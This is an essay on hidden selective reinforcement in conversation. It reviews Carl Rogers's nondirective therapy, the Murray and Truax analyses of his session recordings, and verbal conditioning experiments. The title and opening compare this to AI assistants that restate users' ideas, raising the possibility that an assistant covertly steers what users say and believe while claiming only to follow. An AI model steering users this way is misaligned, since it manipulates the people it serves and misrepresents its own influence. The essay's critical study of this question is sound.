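# Hidden selective reinforcement in counselors and AI assistants that claim only to follow

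## What does it mean to reward some statements while claiming only to follow?

Selective reinforcement in conversation occurs when a listener responds more favorably to some kinds of statement than to others, and the speaker then makes the favored kinds more often. Psychologists began arguing about it in the 1950s over the work of Carl Rogers, an American psychologist who taught counselors to follow their clients without steering them. Some researchers suspected that Rogers and his students still steered clients through small differences in how they replied. The same question now arises with AI assistants, which many people use to think out loud, because they often restate a user's idea and build on it.

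Suppose a woman tells a counselor that she wants to leave her accounting job and open a bakery. She has found an empty shop on a good corner, but she isn't sure her savings would last the winter. The counselor replies that she wants to move from accounting to a bakery and has already found the corner for it, but doesn't mention her savings. She brightens and describes the shop's wide front window and the oven the last tenant left behind. She adds that her brother lost money on a restaurant and that she sometimes thinks she would too. The counselor says that she has the corner, the big window and even an oven, and again leaves out her doubts. The woman then talks about the oven for several minutes.

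The counselor said only what the woman had already said. The replies contain no advice or praise, and she would find nothing in them to correct. But the counselor did not respond to what she said about her savings or her brother, and by the end of the hour she may be talking about little except the shop.

### What Rogers claimed

Rogers called his method nondirective therapy and later client-centered therapy. Its main tool is the reflection, a reply that restates what the client said or felt in the same or similar words. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) wrote that the counselor must give up questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion, and even reassurance. The counselor instead offers understanding and acceptance, and this acceptance "involves neither approval nor disapproval." The counselor should stay equally warm whatever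 attitude the client voices, however absurd or contradictory. Rogers denied that this was "a subtle way of guiding the client" under a pretense of freedom.

The bakery counselor obeys nearly all of these rules but breaks the one requiring acceptance to be the same whatever the client says.

Barbara Brodley, a later practitioner of the method, defined the standard partly by effects. In *Client-Centered Therapy*, Brodley describes nondirectiveness as the absence of attitudes and behaviors that would determine what the client expresses, the form of the expression, or the processes that take place in the client. But Brodley judges individual replies by the therapist's intention. Restatements, summaries, questions and gestures are all acceptable if their only purpose is to check that the therapist has understood. A counselor with only that purpose can still influence the client, for example if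 the counselor finds the bakery easier to understand than the brother's restaurant.

Rogers reported that clients in this kind of therapy changed in a predictable order. Citing case analyses by the psychologist William Snyder, he described a phase of emotional release, then a phase when insight is most prominent, then a rise in positive choices and actions. He asked why results should be so regular when the therapist "serves only a catalytic function," and answered that constructive forces inside the client produce them. But selective reinforcement could produce the same order if therapists replied more warmly to insight than to complaint, and more warmly still to decisions. Both explanations predict the same trend in what clients say, so we can't tell them apart from that trend alone, which is another reason to look closely at the therapists' replies.

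### Why recordings made the claim testable

Rogers's session recordings and transcripts let others check whether he only followed his clients. According to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Carl R. Rogers Collection*, he was the first therapist to record sessions with clients and offer them for study. He recorded entire series of sessions and published hundreds of pages of transcript with his own footnotes, including the 1942 case of a client he called Herbert Bryan. *Non-directive Therapy and Directive Narration*, a 2026 conference paper, describes these publications as part of his effort to bring psychotherapy into scientific psychology. A 2003 catalogue, cited in Zhang's *Analysing Carl Rogers's Psychotherapy* (2026), lists 158 transcripts of sessions with 51 clients.

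Written notes would have been a poor substitute. Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2000), in *Accuracy of investigators' verbatim notes of their forensic interviews*, compared interviewers' notes with audiotapes of 20 interviews with children in suspected abuse cases. The notes, which were supposed to be verbatim, left out 25% of the relevant details that the children gave and 57% of what the interviewers themselves had said. The interviewers also matched fewer than half of the children's details to the right question. They were investigators, not therapists, but their notes were least reliable on what matters most here, which is what the listener said and which reply followed which statement.

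Asking the therapist is not enough either. In his later essay *Empathic*, Rogers reviewed research in which clients and outside judges agreed rather well on how empathic a therapist had been, while therapists' ratings of themselves agreed poorly with both. He also remembered listening to recordings with his students and finding the exact remark that turned "dull and desultory talk" into self-exploration, or that made a promising stretch become superficial. Guenther (2022) writes in *Um, mm-h, Yeah* that the recordings allowed Rogers and his colleagues to study and adjust their own part in the session.

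Anyone with a transcript can sort the client's statements into kinds, rate the warmth of each reply, and check whether some kinds got warmer replies than others. Edward Murray in 1956 and Charles Truax in 1966 did this with Rogers's own cases, and both found that some kinds did.

### Reinforcement from the beginning

The vocabulary for such an effect comes from the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, with whom Rogers later debated the control of human behavior. Skinner (1957), in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, described a hungry pigeon in a box with a plastic disk to peck. Pecks that close an electrical switch form a *response class*, a set of acts that the experimenter treats as the same. The *baseline rate* is how often the bird pecks before the experimenter arranges any reward. The experimenter then connects the switch to a food tray, so that food depends on pecking. This dependence is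 the *contingency*, and it makes the bird peck faster. If the experimenter disconnects the tray, the rate falls to its original level or below it, a process called *extinction*.

A reinforcer is defined by its effect on behavior. Food counts as one here because pecking increases when food follows it, though Skinner noted that the pecking rate stays up only as long as the pigeon remains hungry.

In the bakery conversation, the response class is the set of statements in favor of opening the shop. The baseline is how often the woman made such statements before the counselor's replies began to favor them. The counselor's restatements are only possible reinforcers, because a warm reply reinforces nothing unless the statements it follows become more frequent. One check is extinction, in which the counselor starts to answer plans and doubts in the same way. If the woman's statements in favor of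 the shop then fall back to the baseline, the uneven replies were probably sustaining them. If they stay frequent, she may have made up her mind for reasons of her own, or the effect of the earlier replies may be slow to fade.

Pigeons can keep responding long after reinforcement stops. Skinner described a bird that had received food only once in every 900 pecks; after he disconnected the food tray, it pecked 73,000 times in the next four and a half hours. If people resemble pigeons in this respect, a listener who only occasionally responds warmly to a plan could have a lasting effect on the speaker. Experiments on people would be needed to test this.

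### Eliciting, teaching and carrying over

A reply can affect a speaker in several ways, and researchers have often disagreed because they had different ones in mind.

*Elicitation* is the most immediate. The counselor mentions the oven and the woman talks about it. All conversation works like this, and it need not change what she tends to say later. Zhang studied ten YouTube videos of Rogers's sessions and shows how much elicitation his method involves. Rogers usually prompted the client's account, kept it going with "mm hmm," and restated it whenever it seemed complete. The client usually then said more.

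A *learned change within the conversation* goes further. The woman now brings up the shop more often than she did at the start, even when the counselor has not just mentioned it. Her tendency has shifted, as the pigeon's did. Philip Caracena's doctoral thesis, *Verbal Reinforcement of Client Dependency in the Initial Stage of Psychotherapy* (1965), made this distinction for therapy. It studied therapists' approach (replies that invite more talk on a topic) and avoidance (replies that discourage or divert it) when clients spoke of depending on others. Caracena expected clients to continue the topic after approach and drop it after avoidance. Elicitation could explain that pattern, so the thesis treated learning separately, as a change in the client's probability of continuing.

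*Transfer* is a change in beliefs, self-description or action that persists outside the conversation. For example, the woman tells her sister that she has decided, or she signs the lease. Neither of the other effects guarantees transfer, because people learn what a particular listener likes to hear and talk differently to the next one. Similarly, a student may give a teacher the expected answer and go on believing something else.

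A counselor who keeps mentioning the shop would elicit more talk about it even if the client learned nothing. A transcript in which talk of the shop takes up more and more of the hour is therefore weak evidence of learning, and even weaker evidence about the lease.

### Measuring selectivity

The listener's side needs its own measure. Call the statements of interest class A (plans, say) and the statements for comparison class B (doubts). Then

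selectivity = P(affirm | class A) − P(affirm | class B)

where P(affirm | class A) is the proportion of class A statements that the listener affirms. The measure runs from −1 to +1, and zero means that the listener affirms both classes equally often.

Suppose a speaker voices 20 plans and 20 doubts to each of three listeners.

| Listener | Plans affirmed | Doubts affirmed | Selectivity | Affirmations in all |
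|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 16 (80%) | 6 (30%) | +0.50 | 22 |
| Flattering | 16 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 0 | 32 |
| Moderate | 11 (55%) | 11 (55%) | 0 | 22 |

The flattering listener affirms at the same high rate whatever the speaker says. This may be bad for the speaker in other ways, but it gives her no reason to prefer plans to doubts. The selective listener affirms less overall but does give her a reason to prefer plans. The total number of affirmations doesn't show whether a listener is selective, since the selective and moderate listeners each give 22.

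Raw counts are also misleading. If a speaker voices 30 plans and 10 doubts, a listener who affirms 80% of each will affirm 24 plans and 8 doubts. Plans receive three times as many affirmations, but the listener's selectivity is zero because the speaker voiced three times as many plans.

The formula follows one that psychologists use for contingency. They write ΔP for the probability of an outcome after an action minus its probability without the action. When the two probabilities are equal the contingency is zero and, as *Impaired awareness of action-outcome contingency and causality during healthy ageing* explains, the action has no causal effect on the outcome. Uniform affirmation is the conversational equivalent, at least for the choice between plans and doubts. (If silence earns no approval, it may still encourage the speaker to talk more.)

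An experiment with key presses suggests that the difference in reward between acting and not acting matters more than the amount of reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, gave students a 60% chance of winning coins when they pressed a key and no chance when they did not, a difference (ΔP) of 0.6. In later blocks, pressing still won coins 60% of the time, but not pressing now won them 90% of the time, for a ΔP of −0.3. In the first experiment, pressing on the two main tasks fell from about 0.9 presses a second to under 0.4, although the reward for a press had not changed. These students knew that they were playing for points and that coins might come without a press. A person talking to a counselor has no such instructions, so the result does not show that people track approval in the same way.

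Selectivity also depends on which classes of statements one compares. A listener who responds equally to plans and doubts may still favor talk about feelings over talk about money. The number measures only the listener's behavior, and selective reinforcement also requires that the favored statements become more frequent.

### Selecting without praise

Affirmations are the easiest responses to count, but a listener can favor some statements over others through almost any feature of a reply. The bakery counselor did so without praising anything. Replies to plans and doubts could also be compared by their average length or by how often they include a follow-up question. Suppose a listener says "I understand" after 80% of both plans and doubts, but asks a question after 60% of the plans and 10% of the doubts. The listener's selectivity is 0 when measured by affirmations and +0.50 when measured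 by questions. Summaries are also selective because the listener has to leave something out to keep them short. Silence is harder to interpret, since the speaker may take a pause as an invitation to go on or as a sign that the subject is unwelcome.

Even a close reflection involves choices. Zhang discusses a client, Kathy, who said that she felt very frightened of new relationships with men. Rogers replied that a man's death had made her aware of her fear of new relationships. Rogers had added the idea of awareness, which Kathy could then take up. In a session reprinted in Macmillan's *Humanistic Therapies*, a weeping client says, rather defiantly, "I don't care though." Rogers acknowledges the words, then adds that "some part of you cares because some part of you weeps over it." He may well have been right, but the client had shown both defiance and tears, and his reply emphasized the tears.

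### When the influence is hidden

A listener can be open about rewarding only some statements. For example, a debate coach might tell a student at the start that only the strong arguments will get a response. The influence is hidden when the listener denies it or does not know of it, or when the speaker does not notice it.

Any of these can occur without the others. A counselor might favor certain statements on purpose while telling clients that the session simply goes where they take it. Another might sincerely say the same and be mistaken, which is plausible because therapists' ratings agree poorly with everyone else's. A client might have heard about the practice in advance and still fail to notice it, because each reply on its own accurately reports something the client said. With an AI assistant, the company that built it might also deny the influence or not know of it.

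Rogers himself later recognized that he had steered when he meant to follow. In 1946, he wrote that "vestiges of subtle directiveness" were "all too evident" in the Herbert Bryan sessions, which had appeared in *Counseling and Psychotherapy*, the 1942 book that laid the foundation for nondirective therapy. He added that he and his colleagues had gradually dropped such habits. According to Macmillan, he eventually conceded that nobody can be totally nondirective. Later recordings can show how much of the habit survived in his practice.

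## What did recordings of therapy sessions show?

Edward Murray returned to the Herbert Bryan sessions in 1956. Rogers had printed all eight interviews and had already found traces of steering in them himself. Murray sorted Bryan's statements by content and picked out the remarks in which Rogers seemed mildly approving or disapproving. *A Study of Some Effects of the Therapists' Personality and Behavior* (Lerman, 1963) explains that Murray wrote his scoring rules so that coders would have little to infer. A client statement could express a need, anxiety about a need, or frustration of a need. Under such rules, "I wish someone would just decide for me" would express a need to depend on others, and "I hate having to ask" would express anxiety about that need.

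Over the course of therapy, the kinds of statement that Rogers approved became more common, and the kinds he disapproved became less so. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank reported in *Persuasion and Healing* (1961) that approved kinds rose from 1% of all statements in the second hour to 45% in the eighth, while disapproved kinds fell from 45% to 5%.

Murray also compared the hours with one another. Caracena quotes a correlation of .97 between the number of approvals in an hour and the percentage of Bryan's statements in the approved categories. The correlation for disapproval and the disapproved categories was also .97. (A correlation of 1.00 would mean that the two rose and fell in perfect step.) Murray concluded that selective approval had produced the changes in what Bryan said.

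### Why a correlation of .97 proves so little

Correlations that high are rare in psychology, but these would appear even if Rogers had no influence. Suppose the woman with the bakery plan sees a counselor four times, and her bank becomes steadily more willing to lend between visits. She voices more plans and fewer doubts each time. The counselor affirms exactly half of everything she says.

| Hour | Plans voiced | Plans affirmed | Doubts voiced | Doubts affirmed |
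|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

The counselor's selectivity is zero in every hour, and all the persuasion comes from the bank. Yet the number of plans the counselor affirms has a correlation of 1.00 with the share of plans in the client's talk, because a client who voices more plans gives the counselor more to affirm. The same holds for doubts.

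Murray's figures also seem to come from only a few hours. On the usual test, a correlation of .97 across five hours is significant at the 1% level. Murray reported significance at the 1% level for approval but only at the 5% level for disapproval, which suggests that the disapproval correlation was based on about four hours.

Caracena raised a different objection, reading the data as evidence of elicitation, not learning. Rogers's approvals became more frequent and stronger as therapy went on. If approval immediately prompts more talk of the approved kind, that talk will increase with the approvals whether or not Bryan has learned anything. To show learning, Murray would have had to show that Bryan became more likely to produce approved statements after allowing for how often Rogers prompted them. Even Caracena's reading may credit Rogers with too much influence, since the hourly totals are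 equally consistent with Bryan leading and Rogers following.

Murray's finding about the therapist still holds. Rogers approved some kinds of statement and disapproved others in a case he had offered as nondirective, although it was an early one.

### Truax and the nine kinds of statement

Charles Truax, who worked with Rogers on psychotherapy research, chose a much longer case that had ended well. In *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966), he restated Rogers's claim in terms of learning: a therapist's empathy and warmth can work as reinforcers only if they vary with what the client says.

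Truax drew short excerpts from throughout the therapy. Each contained a remark by Rogers, the client's response and Rogers's next remark. Clinical psychologists rated Rogers's remarks for empathy, warmth and directiveness (how far he led the client). They rated the client's responses on nine scales.

| Kind of client behavior | Roughly what it covers | Did Rogers respond differently to it? |
|---|---|---|
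| Learning of discriminations | telling apart feelings, or sides of oneself, that had run together | Yes |
| Ambiguity | vague statements as opposed to clear ones | Yes, in favor of clear ones |
| Insight | seeing a connection or a reason | Yes |
| Similarity to the therapist's style | putting things the way Rogers put them | Yes |
| Problem orientation | staying with a problem | Yes |
| Catharsis | releasing pent-up feeling | No |
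| Blocking | being unable to go on | No |
| Anxiety | sounding anxious | No |
| Positive or negative feeling | the tone of the feeling expressed | No |

Rogers did respond selectively to five of the nine kinds of behavior. Four of those five became more frequent over the course of therapy (for ambiguity, he favored clear statements, and it was these that increased). Of the four kinds he responded to evenly, three did not change.

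The lower half of the table supports Rogers. He had promised in 1946 to accept whatever attitude the client voiced, and as far as the raters could tell, he responded no less favorably when a client was anxious, stuck or full of bad feeling. He did respond selectively to how clearly and perceptively the client talked, and to how much the client talked like him. The last of these is awkward for him because, although client and therapist might both want clarity and insight, few people enter therapy to pick up the therapist's manner of speaking.

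The match between what Rogers favored and what increased is weaker evidence than it looks. Truax counted seven of the nine kinds as behaving the way reinforcement would predict. But five of the nine changed, and five kinds picked at random as "favored" would include at least four of those that changed in 21 of the 126 possible draws, or one time in six. That calculation also treats the nine scales as separate tests, when several are likely to rise together, because someone who has just distinguished two feelings has probably also spoken clearly and shown some insight.

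### Are clear statements just easier to answer well?

Raters could find more empathy after clear, insightful statements even if Rogers had no preference for them, because such statements are easier to understand and restate. If a client says, "It's everything, I don't know, it's all just sort of there," even an attentive reply will be vague. If the client says, "I'm only angry with my brother when he turns out to be right," the therapist can restate it exactly and sound very understanding. A client who talked the way Rogers did would be even easier for him to paraphrase.

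This explanation is probably partly right, and it would mean that Rogers could be entirely sincere in saying that he only followed. But the client in this example still gets a better answer by being clear. Over many hours, that could teach someone to be clear, whatever the reason for the better answers.

A more serious rival explanation is that the client was getting better anyway. If time, or relief at having someone to talk to, made the client's thinking clearer, the clearer statements would have drawn better replies, and both would appear in the ratings even if the replies had no effect. This is hard to rule out because Truax studied only one client, with no other case for comparison, and chose a successful one. Almost every theory of therapy predicts that insight will increase in a client who recovers. It would have been more informative to study a failed case with an equally selective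 therapist, or a successful case with a therapist who wasn't selective.

### What the raters were rating

A rater who reads both sides of an exchange may rate the therapist as more empathic because the client showed insight, which would create a link between insight and empathy where none existed. Truax tested for this bias in another 1966 study. Four raters judged therapists' empathy in excerpts from recordings and in copies from which he had erased everything the client said. The two sets of ratings correlated at .68.

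Rennie, Burke and Toukmanian, in *Counsellor Communication Style as a Determinant of Rater-Perceived Empathy*, list several weaknesses in that test. Truax used only five therapists, so raters might have recognized the voices and carried over an impression of a good or bad therapist from one version to the other. He also did not analyze whether the order in which raters heard the versions affected their ratings. Erasing the client's speech left silences of the original length, so raters could still tell how much of the time the therapist had been talking.

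They repeated the test with 64 counselors, all of them students, and put standard pauses between the counselors' remarks. For half of the counselors, raters heard the same three and a half minutes with and without the client. For the rest, the version without the client came from a different part of the interview. The correlations were .61 and .51.

The correlation of .61 is close to the maximum these ratings could reach. The four raters' average scores had reliabilities of .65 and .69, and measures with those reliabilities would correlate at only about .67 even if they measured exactly the same thing. So removing the client changed the ratings very little. Raters seem to have been judging the counselor's manner. They gave higher scores to counselors who used open invitations to talk, and lower scores to those who asked closed questions or gave interpretations and advice.

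Since raters apparently pay little attention to the client, this result makes it less likely that Truax's raters were only crediting Rogers for the client's insight. But it also means that "empathy" may be the wrong name for what varied. Truax and his colleague Robert Carkhuff used a definition of empathy that requires the therapist to be sensitive to the client's current feelings, and nobody can judge that without hearing the client. Rogers may instead have had a more inviting manner after an insight, which would still be a plausible reinforcer.

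The erasure tests also compared one counselor with another. Truax's argument depended on moment-to-moment differences in Rogers's replies, and raters who can tell an inviting counselor from a brusque one may be much worse at detecting those. In the study by Rennie and colleagues, pairs of raters agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of about .32. Raters from one of the two training programs also gave consistently lower scores than raters from the other. The obvious remedy is to have one group rate only the therapist's replies and another group rate the client's statements without ever seeing the replies.

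### Larger samples

While Truax and Murray each studied one of Rogers's clients, other researchers recorded many therapists, most of them not Rogerians. Albert Bandura, David Lipsher and Paula Miller (1960) adapted Murray's scoring system to study hostility. According to Lerman, their main contribution was a three-part unit: a client's statement, the therapist's response and the client's next statement. The last statement of one unit is also the first of the next, so coders can trace how the client and therapist influence each other throughout an interview.

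Bandura and colleagues classed each therapist response as approach or avoidance. Approach responses included approval, reflection, support, exploration and interpretation. Avoidance responses included disapproval, changing the subject, mislabeling what the client had said, and ignoring it. Under this scheme, the bakery counselor approached the woman's plans by restating them and avoided her doubts by ignoring them. Even a reflection counts as encouragement to continue. Silence fit neither class because clients sometimes took it as approach and sometimes as avoidance.

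Clients usually went on talking about hostility after an approach response and usually dropped it after avoidance. In 1962 C. L. Winder, working with Bandura and others, found the same for dependency and hostility in the first two recorded sessions of 23 patients. Caracena then studied dependency in 72 recordings of 60 clients and 30 therapists at the Michigan State University Counseling Center, and again clients continued after approach and tended to stop after avoidance. Lerman found the same pattern for hostility, dependency and sex in 38 interviews. Kopplin found it for friendship, self-assertion and vaguely expressed emotion, and also found that clients would take up any of these topics when the therapist raised it first.

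Elicitation is about as well supported as anything in this literature. The effect is not very surprising, since one of Caracena's examples of a reply that prompts more of the same is "Tell me more about that," and people generally say more when asked.

There is less independent evidence than the number of studies suggests. Caracena supplied some of the recordings that Lerman used, and several of the later theses came from the same counseling center and used versions of the same scoring manual. Lerman and her fellow coder were also among the 17 therapists whose interviews they scored. Two coders independently scored most of the recordings, and Lerman argued that good agreement between them would offset the bias, but it would not if both coders shared an expectation.

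The definitions are also a problem. Coders counted a reply as approach if it seemed *designed* to bring out more on the topic. A coder who hears the client continue on the tape may be more likely to think the therapist intended it. Truax's raters faced the same difficulty, but here the source of bias is the client's next remark.

Winder and colleagues reported that patients whose therapists approached their talk of dependency tended to remain in treatment, while those whose therapists avoided it more often left early. That would be a kind of transfer, since returning for the next session is an action outside the conversation. But three of the therapists had only patients who left, so something else about those therapists may have driven the patients away. Caracena tried to draw clients who left and clients who stayed from the same therapists, and found no relation between approach and staying.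 In a small side study, clients whom therapists liked after the first meeting were more likely to remain, though Caracena could not say whether clients stayed because they were liked or because therapists held on to the ones they liked.

### Did clients learn anything during the hour?

Caracena's thesis is the most useful of these studies because it tested for learning separately. For elicitation, the comparison is

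P(client continues | therapist approaches) − P(client continues | therapist avoids)

and a positive value is enough. To test for learning, Caracena divided each interview into an earlier and a later segment and looked for two changes in clients whose therapists approached dependency most consistently:

1. an increase in P(client continues | therapist approaches), meaning that the same reply from the therapist now has more effect than it had at the start;
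2. an increase in the probability that the client brings up dependency without an immediately preceding prompt.

Both tendencies rose, as expected, but neither rise was statistically significant. Clients who rarely raised the topic at first raised it more often later, and clients who often raised it at first did so less, regardless of how their therapists had responded. Extreme scores usually move closer to the average when measured again, so changes like these can happen without the therapist's influence. Caracena suggested that the first group might also have been getting used to the situation, while the second grew tired of the subject.

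One result did favor learning. The association between how often a therapist approached dependency and how readily that therapist's clients continued the topic became significantly stronger from the first segment to the second. But it remained fairly weak, and chance could explain the number of clients who became more responsive.

An effect would have been hard to detect in this test. Only two of the therapists avoided dependency more often than they approached it, so Caracena could compare only therapists who approached it consistently with those who did so somewhat less consistently. This is like studying the effect of food on pecking by comparing pigeons fed for nearly every peck with pigeons fed for most pecks. The interviews were also first or second sessions, whereas the client in Rogers's long case had many more hours in which to learn. A change too slow to show within one hour might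 be large by the end of a long therapy.

Caracena explained the immediate effect by suggesting that clients arrive with a habit of following direction, learned from parents, teachers or ordinary social life. The therapist uses this habit from the first hour without having to train it. If so, a therapist can decide what a client talks about without changing the client, and the influence should end when the therapist stops prompting. The recordings can't show whether it does, because no therapist stopped on purpose. Laboratory experimenters could withdraw the reward and see what happened to the response.

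### Why therapists favor what they favor

In these studies therapists' selectivity seems to come partly from training and partly from temperament. Caracena found that staff therapists approached dependency more often than trainees did. Mills (1964), in *Liking as a Therapist Variable in the Psychotherapeutic Interaction*, found the same in fifth interviews and concluded that approaching dependency was a tool therapists learn with experience. Approaching hostility did not vary with experience, and Mills thought it depended more on the individual. Hartzell (1967), in *A Preliminary Study of Nurturant and/or Aggressive Therapists' Responsiveness to Expressions*, reached similar conclusions about 42 therapists, but from largely the same recordings. Evidence from elsewhere is less clear. Kamerschen found no difference when comparing three levels of experience at once, but the least experienced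 therapists approached both topics less than the other two groups combined.

Bandura and colleagues had found some signs that therapists who were anxious about hostility avoided it in their clients. Lerman had three senior staff members rate the 17 therapists on their anxiety about hostility and dependency. She did not find the same pattern for hostility, but she found a similar one for dependency. She also found that the therapists responded differently to men and women who spoke of dependency or hostility. No theory of therapy recommends avoiding a topic because it makes the therapist uncomfortable, and a therapist who does so is unlikely to notice.

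Clients influence therapists as well. Kopplin called this two-way influence "mutual elicitation." If a therapist responds warmly to an insight and the client then says something even more interesting, the therapist has also been rewarded and may respond more warmly to the next insight. The transcript would then show the therapist's selectivity and the client's favored statements increasing together, and it would be a mistake to attribute the whole process to either person.

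### Was Truax's result repeated?

In a 1968 study of group therapy, Truax compared clients by how much their therapists' empathy, warmth and genuineness rose when the client was engaged in self-exploration. Clients whose therapists responded more selectively explored themselves more and tended to have better results from therapy. This goes beyond the Rogers case because it compares clients who received more selective responses with clients who received less selective ones. It supports only part of the earlier result, because it covers one kind of client behavior rather than nine. Truax also did not control how selectively the therapists responded. A client whose self-exploration is vivid may draw an unusually warm response from any therapist, and may have been likely to do well anyway.

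Most later work has studied therapists who don't claim to be nondirective. Andrés-López (2024) coded how therapists used verbal reinforcement in 60 sessions of behavior therapy, and observed that the subject was still relatively unexplored in clinical settings. Valero-Aguayo (2024) followed three people with different problems through eight sessions in which the therapist deliberately reinforced selected kinds of talk. Parallel baselines made it possible to compare how each person talked before and after the reinforcement began, and the clients' talk shifted in the intended direction. This design addresses many of the problems in Murray's and Truax's studies, but the therapist was openly trying to change what clients said. The results show that selective responses can shape what clients say in therapy, but not how much Rogers's unplanned responses did so.

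### How client-centered writers answered

Client-centered researchers themselves found that a therapist's replies affect what the client says next. *Client-Centered Therapy: The Evolution of a Revolution* (Bozarth, Zimring and Tausch, 2002) reviews this early work, including William Snyder's 1945 analysis of 48 interviews and a study by D. V. Bergman from around 1950. Bergman found that clients tended to continue exploring themselves after a reflection of feeling, and to stop after an interpretation or an explanation of how counseling works. Rogers's followers took this as a reason to reflect feelings, but a behaviorist could take it as evidence that reflections control what the client does.

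Some of them gave up the strong form of the claim. Snyder, whose case analyses Rogers had cited in 1946, wrote in 1961 that "therapists are people, rather than minor gods of some sort," in a passage that Lerman quotes. He thought the laws of learning applied to therapists as much as to anyone, and that it was unreasonable to expect them not to evaluate their clients. Rogers had already made a similar concession in a footnote to his 1957 paper on the necessary conditions of therapy, where he said that completely unconditional regard could exist only in theory. He said an effective therapist would feel unconditional regard at many moments and only conditional regard at others.

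Another defense is that Rogers could have regarded his client with constant warmth while responding more fully to an insight than to a muddled remark. By unconditional regard he meant prizing a person so fully that nothing the person does can alter it. A parent can love a child just as much on a bad day and still show more delight when the child works something out. This defense may well be true, and Truax's ratings can't refute it, since they measured only what Rogers said. But the client could observe only Rogers's words and manner, and if insights got fuller replies, the client could learn from that difference whatever Rogers felt.

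After these results, Truax still believed that empathy and warmth helped people, and he proposed that they did so partly because therapists gave more of them at some moments than at others. On this view, the selectivity that Rogers disowned was one reason his method worked. A therapist who accepted this would have to decide whether to keep telling clients that they alone set the direction of the session.

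## Can a listener's small signals change what people say and believe?

The recordings could not show whether clients were following their therapists' signals or changing for some other reason, because no therapist gave the signals according to a plan. In a verbal conditioning experiment, by contrast, the experimenter picks a class of words or statements in advance, responds to it with a small signal, such as a murmur or a nod, and measures whether people produce more of it. Psychologists had published several hundred of these experiments by the time Kennedy's *A comparison of the reinforcing value of five stimuli conditions* appeared in 1967.

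### Rewarding plural nouns

Many studies of this question follow the plan of one experiment. Greenspoon (1955), in *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds*, asked people to say any words they liked, in no particular order, for 50 minutes. The experimenter murmured "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun in one group and "huh-uh" in another, while a control group heard neither sound. Greenspoon withheld the sounds in the second half of the session to see whether any change would last without them.

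Plural nouns were a good test of whether a listener's signals change what people say, because hardly anyone cares how many they use. A client may show more insight simply because they are recovering, but recovery wouldn't make them use more plural nouns.

According to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Verbal Conditioning*, people in Greenspoon's experiment who heard "mmm-hmm" after saying plural nouns produced more than twice as many of them, people who heard "huh-uh" produced fewer, and the control group did not change. Greenspoon also tried both sounds after words that were not plural nouns. Kennedy notes that even "huh-uh", which had discouraged plural nouns, made these other words more frequent.

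Greenspoon briefly interviewed all the participants afterward and dropped from the analysis those who had worked out the connection, as Dixon (1966) explains in *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning*. Researchers long disputed whether the others had really noticed nothing.

*Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* reports a Harvard repetition of the experiment. Fifteen psychology students each tested one or two fellow students, who had to say 800 words. Some experimenters said "mmm-hmm" or "good" after the target words, and others wrote those words down with an obvious movement of the hand. Plural nouns increased in 13 of 14 people, by a median of 95%, and writing the words down worked about as well as the spoken signals. The signals changed which words people chose but did not make them speak faster overall.

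The Harvard students also tried rewarding adverbs, but nine of the 16 people used none before the rewards began, so the experimenter had nothing to reward. A listener who only responds to what a speaker says can't bring out a kind of statement the speaker never makes.

In a second experiment, the students rewarded either travel words or words for living things. The rewarded kind increased in 14 of 16 people, by a median of 175%, while the other kind did not change significantly. When the students stopped responding, the rewarded kind fell in 13 of 16, by a median of 45%. A person with exactly those changes would go from 10 travel words to about 27, then down to about 15. The return to baseline was only partial, but the last period was short and might have ended before the decline did.

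The Harvard experimenters concluded that the effect was easy to reproduce, but others found it harder. *The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior*, by the Harvard psychologist William Verplanck, describes an introductory laboratory class that tried to reproduce it with smiles, "Mmmm" and "Good." A few students succeeded with some of the people they tested, but most failed with everyone.

### Trying it on friends and roommates

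Saying single words to someone with a data sheet is not much like talking to a counselor. Verplanck (1955), in *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, asked 17 students to try the same thing in ordinary conversation. They talked with 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, but also an uncle, a date and a stranger. None of the 24 knew they were in an experiment. The topics included vacations, Marxism and Liberace.

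Each conversation lasted at least half an hour. For the first ten minutes the student said almost nothing and counted the other person's statements, disguising the tally marks as doodles. A statement counted as an opinion only if it began with a phrase like "I think" or "I believe." In the next ten minutes the student either agreed with every opinion or paraphrased it. In the last ten the student disagreed with every opinion or fell silent. With seven of the 24 people, the student agreed in the first and last periods and was silent in the middle one, to check whether opinions simply became more common as a conversation went on.

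| People | First 10 minutes | Second 10 minutes | Third 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 32% (no response) | 56% (agreement or paraphrase) | 33% (disagreement or silence) |
| 7 | 57% (agreement) | 30% (silence) | 60% (agreement) |

The percentages are the median share of statements that began as opinions. The typical person in the larger group made five to six statements a minute throughout, so their opinions rose from about 17 in ten minutes to about 32. Paraphrase worked as well as agreement on average but much less predictably, producing both the smallest increase and the largest.

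For all 24 people, opinions made up a larger share of what they said when the student responded to opinions by agreeing or paraphrasing. If each person had been equally likely to go either way, the odds against all 24 changing in this direction would be about 17 million to one. This rules out luck but not bias, because the students gave the rewards, decided what counted as an opinion, kept the tally and knew which result to expect, and only one of them used a tape recorder. Verplanck considered whether the students had made up their data but rejected the idea "without hesitation" because of their earlier work and the consistency of the results.

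He was probably too quick to do so. In 1961 Nathan Azrin and colleagues repeated the study with 19 student experimenters. Kennedy reports that only two of the 19 followed the procedure, and that Azrin's group found signs that some had invented part or all of their data. Azrin's group then tried four experienced experimenters, and none could complete a session. When these experimenters gave no reaction, all 12 people they were talking to left the room within ten minutes. A year later Roger Ulrich tried again with 151 students. About one in five followed the procedure to the end, and their results showed no significant effect from giving or withdrawing the rewards.

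After this, Verplanck's percentages can't be used to measure how strongly agreement affects conversation. Ulrich's result is direct evidence against a large effect, though the minority who finished may have been unusual. The walkouts also point to a flaw in the design. Seven of Verplanck's own speakers had left or stopped talking in the last period. When a friend suddenly stops reacting, the conversation itself breaks down, and the speaker loses more than a reward for opinions. Later experimenters made a fairer comparison by having the listener respond at the same rate but no longer tying the responses to opinions.

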